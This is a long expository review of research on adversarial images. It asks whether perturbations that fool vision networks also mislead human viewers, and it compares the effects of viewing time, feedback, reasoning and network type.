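An attack of only 8 levels can probably mislead people who have no time limit because Bartoldson and colleagues made it against a network trained on attacked pictures, whose answers small changes seldom altered. They argue that images made against such a robust network can mislead people even with extra time, whereas images made against ordinary networks mislead only people in a hurry. Experiment SI-5 casts some doubt on the claim about ordinary networks, since its listed methods don't include robust training and its unhurried participants still made extra errors.

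*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a second example, from a lecture at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. The speaker showed the audience a short list of possible labels and two pictures attacked within the same limit of 8 levels. Most people called a house a road and a sea a mountain, as the network had. Because the two pictures were chosen, they show that such changes are possible but not how common they are.

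Sometimes a network's "wrong" label is acceptable for a simpler reason, which is that many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one official label. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), an attack cut a network's accuracy, measured against the official labels, from 77% to 8%. The researchers showed each attacked photograph to five people, who agreed with 22% of the network's answers. Some of those answers presumably still matched the official label. In other cases the attack had changed the network's answer to another object in the photograph, so people who agreed with it were right.

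### Accuracy at different perturbation sizes

Human accuracy in these tests depended on more than ε. People made few errors on photographs at ε = 16 but lost about a quarter of their accuracy on the CIFAR-10 selection at ε = 8. The CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, compared with 256 in the other test, so a few altered pixels can make up a whole ear or wing. The researchers also chose the CIFAR-10 pictures for their difficulty and made them with a robust network.

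How accurate people are also depends on the purpose of the change. Tramèr and colleagues edited digits by hand so that people would read them differently, and they usually succeeded within a fixed limit on pixel changes. Papernot and colleagues made their changes to fool a network, and most people could still read the result. The limit on an attacker's changes, ε, therefore doesn't determine what a person will see.

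People can often see that a picture has been altered and still recognise what it shows. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people correctly identified altered pictures more than half the time at ε = 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Veerabadran and colleagues' participants still named most objects correctly at 16/255.

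Researchers have paid less attention to large changes to an image that leave the network's answer the same. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) points out that researchers already know how to measure human accuracy as a perturbation grows, but had not done so for these images. Such measurements would show how large the change must be before people stop recognising an object that a network still labels as before.

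### How networks compare

The 73.7% in the table was the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Bartoldson and colleagues published it in 2024, nearly 3 points above the previous record. RobustBench, a public ranking that tests networks with a standard set of four attacks, is the usual place to look for a newer record. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 networks from the ranking at this perturbation size, and the newest dated from 2024. Someone may have reached a higher score outside the ranking.

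People scored about 17 points higher than that network, but the comparison favours them because the attacker computed every perturbation against the network and could not do the same for the three people. GPT-4 had the same advantage, and Bartoldson and colleagues warn that its score of 85.3% does not make it more robust than their network. In their small trial, telling GPT-4 that some pictures might have been attacked improved its performance by about 5%. The version they used is far behind the models of 2026, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

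A fairer test uses alterations that are not computed against any particular network. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Six people labelled 25 photographs at each of four difficulty levels, with no time limit. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% even at the hardest level, where the pattern was about half opaque. Most of the five networks tested, given the same ten options, often did much worse even with the faintest pattern. However, the researchers had chosen a pattern that worked especially well against some networks, so this test also favours people to some extent.

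The gap depends a good deal on the network. The researchers tested 36 networks on a wider set of alterations, including random colour changes, added objects and artistic versions of the same subjects. On average, these changed 34.3% of the correct answers of networks trained on labelled pictures, and 27.9% for the group that includes CLIP and similar networks, which learn by matching pictures with text. The best single network, DINOv2-G, lost only 10.3% of its correct answers. It had learned from a carefully selected collection of unlabelled pictures.

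Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained three copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, on a mixture of ordinary and patterned photographs. The copy they compared with people became much more accurate on the patterned photographs. The retrained networks could also handle patterns of a different shape, but they still made mistakes on patterns in colours they hadn't been trained on.

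## Why extra time and attention help

Elsayed and colleagues showed people each picture once, briefly, followed by a mask. A longer look gives signals time to travel back and forth between brain areas. It also lets viewers move their eyes, pick out the object and check their first impression. These processes happen together in ordinary viewing, so it is hard to tell how much each one helps with an adversarial image.

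### What the visual system does after the first glance

Signals from the eye pass through a chain of brain areas (V1, V2 and V4) to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the pattern of activity reflects which object is in view. *What Takes the Brain so Long* (Benoni, Harari and Ullman, 2020) cites recordings in which the first signs of an object's category appeared after about 75 to 80 ms. Researchers call one pass along this chain a feedforward sweep. *Beyond core object recognition* describes the sweep as largely sufficient for recognising objects in plain view, but probably not partly hidden ones. The networks in the 2018 study have only this forward pass.

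The brain also has feedback connections, which run from higher areas to lower ones, and lateral connections, which link neurons within an area. Both make processing "recurrent", meaning that signals loop. For example, if a higher area tentatively identifies a cat, feedback could change how a lower area processes a faint edge where an ear should be. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every forward connection in this part of the brain has at least one feedback or lateral connection alongside it.

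A mask shortens recurrent processing but probably does not prevent it. According to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, feedback can affect the next lower area in as little as 10 ms, so it can begin during a 63 ms exposure. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, researchers recorded brain activity while people watched very fast streams of pictures. When each picture was shown for less time, the first response peaked earlier, but information about the category emerged later. The researchers concluded that recurrent activity takes longer when the first sweep provides less information. Human vision during brief viewing is therefore only roughly comparable to a one-pass network.

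Eye movements are easier to rule out. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* reports that people normally make one only every 200 to 250 ms. Only about the central 5 degrees of vision is sharp, so participants looking at a picture 14.2 degrees wide saw roughly a tenth of its area sharply. With more time, a viewer can look at the ears, then the paws, then the whiskers.

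Selective attention gives some places or features more weight than others, with or without eye movement. It could help a viewer follow an animal's outline and discount the speckle around it. A 63 ms exposure leaves little time to redirect attention once the picture appears, but participants could prepare because they knew where it would be and which two classes to expect.

Deliberate checking means comparing parts of the picture with what one knows, such as by asking whether a dog would have such long whiskers. Participants had more than two seconds to answer, so they had time to think, but they had seen the picture only briefly and had to check it from memory.

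### Pictures that the brain resolves late

The best evidence that some pictures need more than a feedforward sweep comes from monkeys, whose visual system resembles ours. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical…* (2019), Kar, Kubilius and colleagues tested 88 people, two macaques and AlexNet on 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. Most of the images showed computer-generated objects on unrelated backgrounds. They selected 266 "challenge" images, on which the monkeys did much better than AlexNet, and 149 "control" images, on which the monkeys and AlexNet did about equally well.

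They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. For each 10 ms window, they trained simple classifiers to identify the object from the neural activity, and noted when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys' choices. This took a median of 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images. IT cortex began responding to both sets at the same time, so the delay did not come from slower signals from the eye. When they matched the two sets for brightness, contrast and similar properties, a delay of about 24 ms remained.

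The delay was nearly as long (28 ms) when the monkeys viewed the images without having to name anything. This suggests that the extra processing is automatic rather than deliberate checking. Kar and colleagues estimate that 30 ms is enough for at least two more processing stages, but they could not tell whether the additional signals came from higher areas, lower areas or IT itself. They inferred recurrence from the timing and did not test it by switching off feedback connections.

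In a further experiment, the monkeys saw each image for 34 to 267 ms, followed by a mask. The researchers measured performance as d′, on which 0 means guessing and 2 means about 84% correct for an unbiased viewer. The monkeys' d′ was lower for challenge images than for control images by 0.5 at 34 ms, 0.81 at 67 ms and 0.33 at 100 ms, but the difference had disappeared at 267 ms. The 2018 study showed its images for 63 ms, which is close to the 67 ms exposure that produced the largest difference here.

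Masks have a similar selective effect on people. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017), a mask disrupted recognition of partly visible objects if it appeared within 100 ms of the picture's onset. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), a mask after 50 to 100 ms reduced how much an object's surroundings helped people recognize it, but a mask after 200 ms did not. Masks made no difference when objects had almost no surroundings.

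None of these pictures was adversarial. An adversarial perturbation resembles clutter in some ways, so the same processing might help to overcome it, but results from artificial networks give a reason for doubt. Kar and colleagues found that deeper one-pass networks, from the Inception and ResNet families, solved many of the challenge images and predicted the late IT activity better than AlexNet did. They suggested that additional layers perform some of the same functions as loops in the brain. Yet Elsayed and colleagues fooled networks from these same two families, so whatever help the additional layers gave with difficult pictures did not protect the networks from an attack.

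### How long people need to look

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how long people need to see ordinary photographs to recognize what they show. They used 4,771 pictures of household objects from ImageNet and ObjectNet, a test set of photographs taken in people's homes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms, or for 10 seconds, and a mask followed. Participants then had unlimited time to choose among 50 labels, so a random guess had a 2% chance of being correct. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which most viewers named the object correctly.

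People needed only a brief exposure to recognise most pictures. In a smaller laboratory version, 12 people were nearly 100% accurate after 10 seconds, even on the hardest pictures. Most networks, including ResNet-50, were much less accurate on pictures that people needed longer to recognise. CLIP and related models improved more evenly across easy and hard pictures as they grew larger.

Among the pictures that ResNet-50 labelled correctly, those that people recognised slowly needed a much smaller adversarial perturbation to fool it. The model also learned the slowly recognised pictures later in training, and its predictions for them stabilised in later layers. Using these three measures together to sort pictures into short, medium and long viewing times gave 47.7% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among three equally large groups.

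Pictures that people need more time to recognize may be atypical examples that lie close to another category for both people and networks. Mayo and colleagues did not test people on adversarial pictures, so their results do not establish that extra time helps people overcome a perturbation. The results do suggest testing perturbations on these slower pictures, because a perturbation might mislead unhurried people more often on them. Elsayed and colleagues probably left out many such pictures, because they used only photographs that all ten of their networks classified correctly.

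The viewing times for individual pictures are rough estimates, because only seven people saw each picture at each duration. If 40% of all people could recognise a picture at some duration, there would be a 29% chance that at least four out of seven did. The study also tested no durations between 250 ms and 10 seconds, the range in which people start to move their eyes and check details.

Benoni and colleagues covered much of that range with 332 students and ten very small crops of photographs, such as part of a horse or a pair of glasses. Each crop showed just enough for people to recognise the object. A different group of students saw the crops under each condition and named the objects in their own words.

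| Exposure | Correct with a mask | Correct without a mask |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 18% | 45% |
| 500 ms | 45% | 48% |
| 1,000 ms | 50% | 59% |
| 2,000 ms | 60% | 59% |
| Until the viewer answered | not tested | 69% |

Other students recognised 73% of the whole objects when each was shown for only 50 ms and followed by a mask, so the crops needed far more time to reach a similar score. Benoni and colleagues doubt that eye movements explain this, since the crops were only 3 degrees wide and participants were told to keep looking at a central mark. They propose that the brain repeatedly compares parts of the crop with stored knowledge of objects. The improvement took seconds, much longer than the 30 ms delay in monkeys, so "extra time" probably covers more than one process.

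### Two explanations for why unhurried people are harder to fool

Elsayed and colleagues believed that the images fooled only hurried people, and they offered two possible explanations. One is that feedback and lateral connections make people more robust to adversarial images in general. The other is that unhurried people are still highly vulnerable, but attacks computed on one-pass networks don't work on them because the full human visual system is too different from those networks.

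If feedback protects people from adversarial images, engineers might make networks more robust by adding it. But if people resist the attacks only because they transfer badly from networks to human vision, adding feedback would not help against an attacker who can compute perturbations for the new network. In that case, an attacker who found a good enough substitute for human vision could also fool people, even if they looked for as long as they liked.

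Both explanations assume that extra time really does weaken the perturbation's influence. The evidence for this is thin, as the previous section showed, and adding viewing time to the earlier bell-curve model shows how errors could fall without any change in the influence. Suppose a picture of a cat provides evidence for "cat" at a rate s, the perturbation provides evidence for "dog" at a rate a, and random noise in the brain partly averages out over a viewing time t. The net evidence, in standard deviations of the noise, is then

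z = (s − a) · √t / σ,

where σ is the noise in one unit of time. Let s and σ be 1 and a be 0.1. After one unit of time, the viewer is right 81.6% of the time with the perturbation and 84.1% without it, a gap of 2.5 points. After nine units the figures are 99.7% and 99.9%, a gap of only 0.2 points, although the perturbation still cancels a tenth of the evidence.

Researchers have used models of this kind for decisions about still pictures as well as moving ones. Benoni and colleagues doubt that such a model explains their results, because the picture did not change and viewers had to choose among thousands of possible objects. The model is a better fit for a choice between two options, such as cat and dog.

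An experiment could separate the protection and transfer explanations by showing hurried and unhurried people images from two kinds of attack, one computed on one-pass networks and the other on feedback networks that imitate longer human viewing. Under both explanations, the one-pass attack should lose much of its effect when people have more time. The attack on feedback networks should keep working on unhurried people if the transfer explanation is right and lose its effect if the protection explanation is right.

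If small perturbations of the new kind misled people who had plenty of time, that would be strong evidence for the transfer explanation, as long as the pictures still showed their original objects. A negative result would be less informative, because it could mean that people are robust or that the networks are poor copies of human vision. Researchers have since tailored attacks to biological vision, which makes this test more realistic than it was in 2018.

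### Do networks with feedback resist attacks?

Researchers can also test the protection explanation on machines. If feedback itself gives protection, a network with feedback should classify adversarial images more accurately than a similar one-pass network, even in a white-box attack, where the attacker knows all the weights and computes the perturbation for that network.

Such tests are easy to get wrong. The attacker has to compute gradients through every cycle of the loop, and some designs make those gradients unreliable. The attack then fails even though a better search would find harmful perturbations. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023) warns that many defences have given a false sense of security in this way, so it designs attacks specifically for its own looping networks.

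*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020) added feedback to a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. The network repeatedly reconstructed the picture from its own interpretation, then classified again. This made it more robust without any training on adversarial images, and its classifications of adversarial pictures improved over the cycles.

Whether this result shows a machine benefiting from a longer look depends on the details of the attack. The researchers tried attacking the network's first answer and its last answer, and reported results for the first-answer attack because it was stronger. The transfer explanation also predicts that later passes would correct errors caused by a perturbation aimed at the first pass. The last-answer attack tested protection more directly, but it was weak partly because the researchers had to approximate some gradients,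 so a better version might have succeeded.

*Predify* (2021) offers stronger evidence that feedback protects networks from attacks. The researchers gave existing networks feedback connections that predict the activity of lower layers. These networks resisted several targeted attacks better than the original one-pass versions. One of the attacks, HopSkipJump, uses only the network's answers, so unreliable gradients cannot explain why it failed more often. However, the researchers tested this attack on only 100 images and one network.

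More cycles do not always help. In *Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops* (2023), a second network computed a correction to the input picture, but passing the picture through this network several times did not significantly improve robust accuracy.

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) tested RAFT, a network that estimates movement between video frames and can refine its estimate any number of times. More refinement made RAFT more robust to white-box attacks. But a network that follows the wiring of a fly's visual system was the least robust of three networks under every adversarial attack tested, so copying a brain's connections does not guarantee protection.

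The *Predify* and RAFT gains therefore held up under the more demanding tests, while either protection or transfer could still explain the clothing result. A model can also be fairly robust without feedback. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a large network that reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 by training on attacked pictures, with about 5 billion examples in all.

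### Networks that look at one place at a time

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), researchers found that imitating the eye's glance at one region of a picture reduced the effect of a perturbation. They argued that this sampling disrupts the perturbation more than it disrupts the network's ability to recognize the object, and suggested that combining several glances might help further.

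*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that networks became more robust when trained on pictures that were sharp at one point and blurred towards the edges. It also tested 49 fixation points per picture, with a separate attack computed for each. Choosing the best point raised accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures, but more on clean ones. The test allowed only small perturbations, up to about one level out of 255, and a real viewer cannot know in advance which point is best.

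Looking in the wrong place can make recognition worse. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) includes an adversarial image of a goldfish that a network recognised when it started near the fish's head but misclassified from the other starting points shown. A simple vote among those glances would therefore have failed. People may do better because they tend to look at informative parts of an object, but this example can't show that because it was chosen to illustrate a network's behaviour.

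### Giving a model more computation per image

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which roughly resembles a person's deliberate checking. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of o1 that accepts images, which they call o1-v, on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures attacked with ε = 16/255. They varied how much computation the model spent on each picture.

More computation consistently improved o1-v's accuracy on the attacked pictures, but only modestly. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack's success rate fell from 46% to 39%. Both figures include ordinary mistakes, because Zaremba and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a success for the attack. More computation also improved accuracy on the clean versions, so some of the gain on the attacked pictures may reflect better recognition.

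The attackers had optimised these pictures against Google's Bard, so the experiment measured how well o1-v resists attacks transferred from another model. A good result would fit either of Elsayed and colleagues' explanations. Zaremba and colleagues left stronger image attacks to future work.

McDonald and colleagues studied that question using three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. The versions differ mainly in how much training they had on attacked pictures. Each version chose a label for each Attack-Bard picture from a list of 30, first directly and then after reasoning in words.

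| Version and its training on attacked pictures | Clean pictures, direct → with reasoning | Attacked pictures, direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5, none | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA, light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA, extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps on attacked pictures mainly when a model is already somewhat robust. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because the gains from reasoning differ little between models. With reasoning, the ordinary model classified 13 more of the 200 attacked pictures correctly, and the two robust versions classified 19 and 22 more. Only the robust versions' gains were statistically significant in the researchers' test.

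White-box attacks produced a clearer contrast. The researchers counted the steps an attack needed to make each model commit a mistake such as calling a round football a cube. They increased the computation by adding text to the question up to five times. At a limit of ε = 64/255, this raised the average number of steps from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most robust version. At a smaller limit of 16/255, it also helped the lightly trained version, which went from 18.8 steps to 27.2.

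This is only loosely comparable to a person finding the answer by looking for longer, because the added text gave the model the correct answer. In the football example, the text included a statement that the ball was round and an instruction to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture. The result shows that a robust model is better at using such help under attack.

In a third test, which came closer to deliberate checking, the researchers let the reasoning model InternVL 3.5 write thousands of words or word fragments about each attacked picture. This made the model significantly more accurate only if they had first made its image-processing component more robust. Further reasoning helps little if that component has already lost the relevant detail. In one example, the robust version repeatedly mentioned a weevil's distinctive snout and named the insect correctly, while the ordinary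 version wrote that there was no snout and got the answer wrong.

The models in both studies are at least a year behind those of December 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The dependence on early visual processing may be more lasting, and people may share it. Unhurried viewers might be accurate mainly because their first glance already preserves the object well, with feedback and checking adding only the last few percentage points.

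### What nobody has isolated yet

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that increases the exposure time of the same adversarial images in steps, from a masked glance to unlimited viewing. Nor does anyone appear to have directed people's attention towards or away from the perturbed regions, or tracked their gaze while they classified such images. The separate effects of time, attention and eye movements on how people classify adversarial images have therefore not been isolated.

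The separate masked and untimed tests by Veerabadran and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of viewing time. A better design would show adversarial, flipped and clean versions of each picture for the exposure times that Benoni and colleagues used. If viewers kept their gaze still in half of the trials, the experiment could also measure how much of any benefit comes from eye movements.

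In the closest study of gaze, *Guiding human gaze with convolutional neural networks* (2017), researchers altered photographs so that DeepGaze, a network that predicts where people look, would predict more or less looking at certain objects. They then tracked the eyes of 23 people. Gaze usually shifted much less than the network predicted, especially where the meaning of the scene guided people's eyes. The participants did not classify the images, so the study does not show whether looking at the right places protects people from choosing a wrong label.

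## The small bias that remains in unlimited viewing

A person who names a perturbed picture correctly may still be slightly influenced by the perturbation. Ordinary naming tasks rarely reveal this, because people simply name the main object. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran several experiments in which recognizing the main object didn't help people choose an answer. They found a small bias in the direction the networks predicted, even with no time limit.

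### Comparing two versions of one picture

In each trial, participants saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph (of an omelette, for example) side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions stayed on the screen until the participant chose one.

Suppose the omelette itself gives a viewer an amount m of evidence for "cat", and the two perturbations add a₁ and a₂. The viewer compares m + a₁ with m + a₂, so m cancels out. If the viewer's impression of each version varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the chance of choosing the first version is

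Φ( (a₁ − a₂) / (√2 · σ) ),

where Φ is again the area under the bell curve. A difference of 0.07σ gives 52%, or two extra choices in every 100. As with the earlier bell-curve example, a shift that small would be almost impossible to detect in a naming task, where errors are rare.

This may be why a different task showed no such bias. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people one perturbed picture at a time for 200 ms, without a mask, and asked them to choose among nine animal names. Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 did not push people's answers towards the target class. The largest perturbations they focused on were equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255, assuming the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1.

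In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) give a general reason for using more sensitive tests. Much of what people know through perception is latent, incomplete or impossible for them to report, whereas researchers can often read a machine's response directly. This is why the paired task has no "can't tell" button, since the bias shows up only when unsure people have to guess.

Veerabadran and colleagues recruited participants online and gave each 104 trials. Eight were checks with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered dog beside an unaltered cat, and the task ended early for anyone who failed one (two in Experiment 4). For the three main experiments, the researchers attacked six ImageNet networks at once, with perturbation sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Because participants used different screens at different distances, the attack also had to work when the picture was rotated,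 shrunk or shifted.

### Three pairings and the doubts they leave

The three main experiments differed in what they paired. The percentages are 95% confidence intervals, averaged over the four perturbation sizes. Chance is 50%.

| Experiment | Example of the two versions | People | Choices that followed the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 53–55% |
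| 3 | An omelette pushed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| 4 | An omelette pushed towards "cat", and the same omelette pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural, since both pictures show a cat and one may well look more like a cat than the other. But a perturbation that raises a network's "cat" score may just sharpen the animal, while the opposite perturbation blurs it. People would then choose the sharper picture without responding to anything else the network uses.

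In Experiment 3, the question named a class that was not in the photograph, so sharpening the object in the photograph would not help. For example, a sharper omelette does not look more like a cat. The control version had the same perturbation flipped left to right, which kept the amount of change equal. This is a stricter control than the upside-down perturbation of 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. However, in a separate test, people found the unflipped versions more distorted, so participants with no better basis for choosing might have picked whichever picture looked odder. The researchers report that perceived distortion did not explain the choices.

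Experiment 4 controls for this problem by asking which version was more cat-like in some blocks of trials and which was more truck-like in others. Someone who always picks the more distorted version will agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, scoring 50%. Any other fixed preference, such as for the brighter or sharper picture, will also give a score of 50%. To score above 50%, participants had to choose differently depending on the question.

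The result of Experiment 4 is open to doubt because the question is odd. Neither omelette looks anything like a cat, and people may have interpreted the request in different ways. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in a summary for a general audience, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. But confusion alone would bring the score closer to 50%, so it can't explain a score above 50%. Experiment 2 also found a bias, using a question that made sense.

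Together, the three experiments make a simple artefact unlikely, but some doubt remains. Each pair of classes in Experiment 4 consisted of an animal and a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. Participants may have noticed only that one version had more curved or furry-looking marks, rather than anything specific to sheep or elephants. Pairing cat with dog would have been a harder test.

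The researchers also told participants that their answers would be compared with those of a machine doing the same task. They asked participants to use their own perceptual judgement, but some may have tried to guess the machine's answer. Such guesses would still depend on a difference that people could detect, but they would not show that the picture looked more like a cat to them.

### How large the bias is

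At ε = 2, participants in Experiment 4 followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, while a network that was not among the six attacked followed it on 85.3%. Random guessing would agree with the perturbation on 50% of trials, so people exceeded chance by 2 percentage points and the network by about 35.

The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, so the true figure is probably between 51% and 53%. If the trials were spread evenly over the four sizes, each person made about 24 choices at ε = 2, and about half a choice more per person matched the perturbation than chance would produce. Detecting this bias in one person would take roughly 5,000 choices. Veerabadran and colleagues could detect it only by combining the answers of nearly 400 people.

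Inattention probably accounts for only a small part of the gap between people and networks. Even if a third of the answers had been random, the rest would have followed the perturbation only 53% of the time.

Larger perturbations had more effect in all three experiments. In Experiment 4, the average over all four sizes was 55% to 57%, so the three larger sizes must have averaged about 57%. In Experiments 3 and 4, the bias grew faster with ε for some classes than for others, but it was above chance for every class or pair of classes when the researchers analysed each one separately.

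Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect on individuals could matter across a large population. They suggest that an attack might make a politician's photograph look slightly more cat-like, but they did not test impressions such as trustworthiness. The experiments also forced people to choose between two versions of the same picture, which people rarely do in daily life.

### Do the same pictures work on people and networks?

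If people and networks responded to the same patterns, the pictures that biased a network most should also bias people most. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by ranking picture pairs by how strongly they biased people and by how strongly they biased a network the researchers had not attacked. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4. The network's response to a particular pair is therefore a poor guide to people's.

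Measurement noise makes these correlations look weaker than the true relation. Based on the numbers of trials and participants, only about 25 people seem to have judged each pair at each perturbation size. With so few answers, a pair with a true rate of 55% would have a measured rate below 45% or above 65% about a third of the time.

The correlations could also be too high because their 1,536 pairs appear to combine all four perturbation sizes. A larger perturbation biases both people and networks more, so some of the correlation could come from differences in size. A separate correlation for each size would show how far people and networks agree about the pictures themselves.

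The researchers also checked whether a few unusual pictures caused the whole effect in Experiment 4. In nearly all conditions, the biases for individual pictures did not differ detectably from a bell-shaped distribution, as expected if many pictures each had a small effect. But each picture received so few judgements that sampling noise alone would produce much the same shape. They also found that perturbations that stood out, such as textures on a plain sky, were not detectably more effective than less noticeable ones.

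### Perturbations from two types of network

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional. They slide small filters across a picture and combine neighbouring details before distant ones, a design partly inspired by the visual system. Self-attention networks, also called vision transformers, have a design that did not come from biology. They divide the picture into patches and combine information from all of them at every stage.

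Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional and self-attention models using two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on the same data. The two groups had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%, respectively). In a version of Experiment 4 with about 380 people, participants followed the convolutional perturbations on 51.5% of trials and the self-attention ones on 52.5%. Both figures were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

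In Experiment 5, 396 people saw two versions of a photograph, both pushed towards the same wrong class at ε = 16, one by each type of network. They more often chose the self-attention version as the one that looked more like that class. The article reports a difference of 10 to 13 percentage points. This means people chose the self-attention version 55% to 57% of the time if the difference is between the shares choosing each version, or 60% to 63% of the time if it is measured from chance.

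To find out why, the researchers ran an edge-detection program on the perturbations. The self-attention perturbations had more edges and also seemed to follow the outlines in the original photographs. People chose the self-attention version more often when it had a larger surplus of edges over the other version, but the correlation was only 0.16. The self-attention networks also relied somewhat more on shape, scoring 46.9% to the other networks' 41.7% on a test that uses photographs repainted in unrelated textures.

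Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that human vision represents images more like a self-attention network does. Experiment 5 supports this less strongly than you might expect from its large sample, because it lacked the alternating questions that made Experiment 4 convincing. People who liked clear lines could have chosen the self-attention version regardless of which class the question named. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets, but that doesn't rule out a preference for visible structure.

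The test with alternating questions found a difference of only one percentage point. By the formula above, if people choose a perturbation 52.5% of the time over one aimed at another class, they should choose it at most about as often over a convolutional perturbation aimed at the same class. People chose the self-attention version at least 55% of the time in Experiment 5, so something other than resemblance to the target class probably contributed. A difference in perturbation size between the two tests could also explain part of the gap.

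A much larger comparison of networks suggests the opposite. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks and compared the location of each perturbation with maps of the parts people find useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face. Attacks on convolutional networks matched these maps better than attacks on vision transformers. The match also worsened as networks became more accurate. The correlation between perturbations and human maps was 0.38 for one network with 79% accuracy on ImageNet and −0.15 for another with nearly 90%.

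The two studies measured different things. Linsley and colleagues looked at where the smallest successful attack changed the picture, but did not show the attacked pictures to people. A perturbation that followed edges in the background would score badly on their measure but could still attract the attention of someone comparing two versions of the picture. Their results make it hard to conclude that self-attention networks are generally closer to human vision, but they don't explain the preference in Experiment 5.

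Training may matter more than the type of network. Linsley and colleagues also trained networks of both types to rely on the parts of images people had marked. Attacks on these networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any other networks. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face but not the rest of the picture.

### What could explain the shared bias?

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images. These statistics describe relations among many pixels, such as how short edges line up to form an object's outline. Simpler statistics describe single pixels, such as how common each brightness level is, or pairs of pixels, such as how similar neighbours tend to be.

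Perturbations from both types of network biased people, which is one argument for this explanation. Only the convolutional type resembles the visual system in its layout, so that resemblance can't be the main cause. People and both types of network have all learned from natural images. The mirrored control in Experiment 3 adds some support, because flipping a perturbation keeps its strength and texture but changes how it fits the photograph.

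The researchers did not test the explanation directly. A direct test would require perturbations that differ in higher-order statistics but match in brightness, contrast and the relations between pairs of pixels. Their edge measurements come closest to this, but edges explained little of which picture people preferred. The term "higher-order statistics" is also too broad to identify which patterns people respond to.

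Work on models of the brain suggests that networks share only part of what they have learned. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) used networks to predict activity in regions of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places. Fourteen standard networks made almost equally accurate predictions, yet a small perturbation that strongly changed one network's prediction had little effect on the others. If all the networks had learned to use the same statistics in the same way, such perturbations should have worked on most of them.

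Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks together, which favours patterns that several networks share. The bias in people may depend on selecting for shared patterns. It was 5 to 7 points with the six networks but only 1.5 to 2.5 points with each group of two, although the networks also differed in other ways.

The fine detail in adversarial images may also help explain why people respond to them only weakly. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, networks that fail to control the activity of visual neurons tend to produce very fine patterns, to which the neurons respond less. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that networks are also more easily fooled than people because they see a narrower range of images, learn only to classify, have little explicit information about depth and separate objects, and mostly lack feedback.

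The bias may be too small to show that people and networks recognise objects in a shared way. The paired task rules out the explanation that the main object drowned out the perturbation, because the object was the same in both versions. People therefore either barely detected these patterns or gave them little weight. At ε = 2 the changes are so faint that poor visibility could explain much of this, but even the larger perturbations produced only a modest bias.

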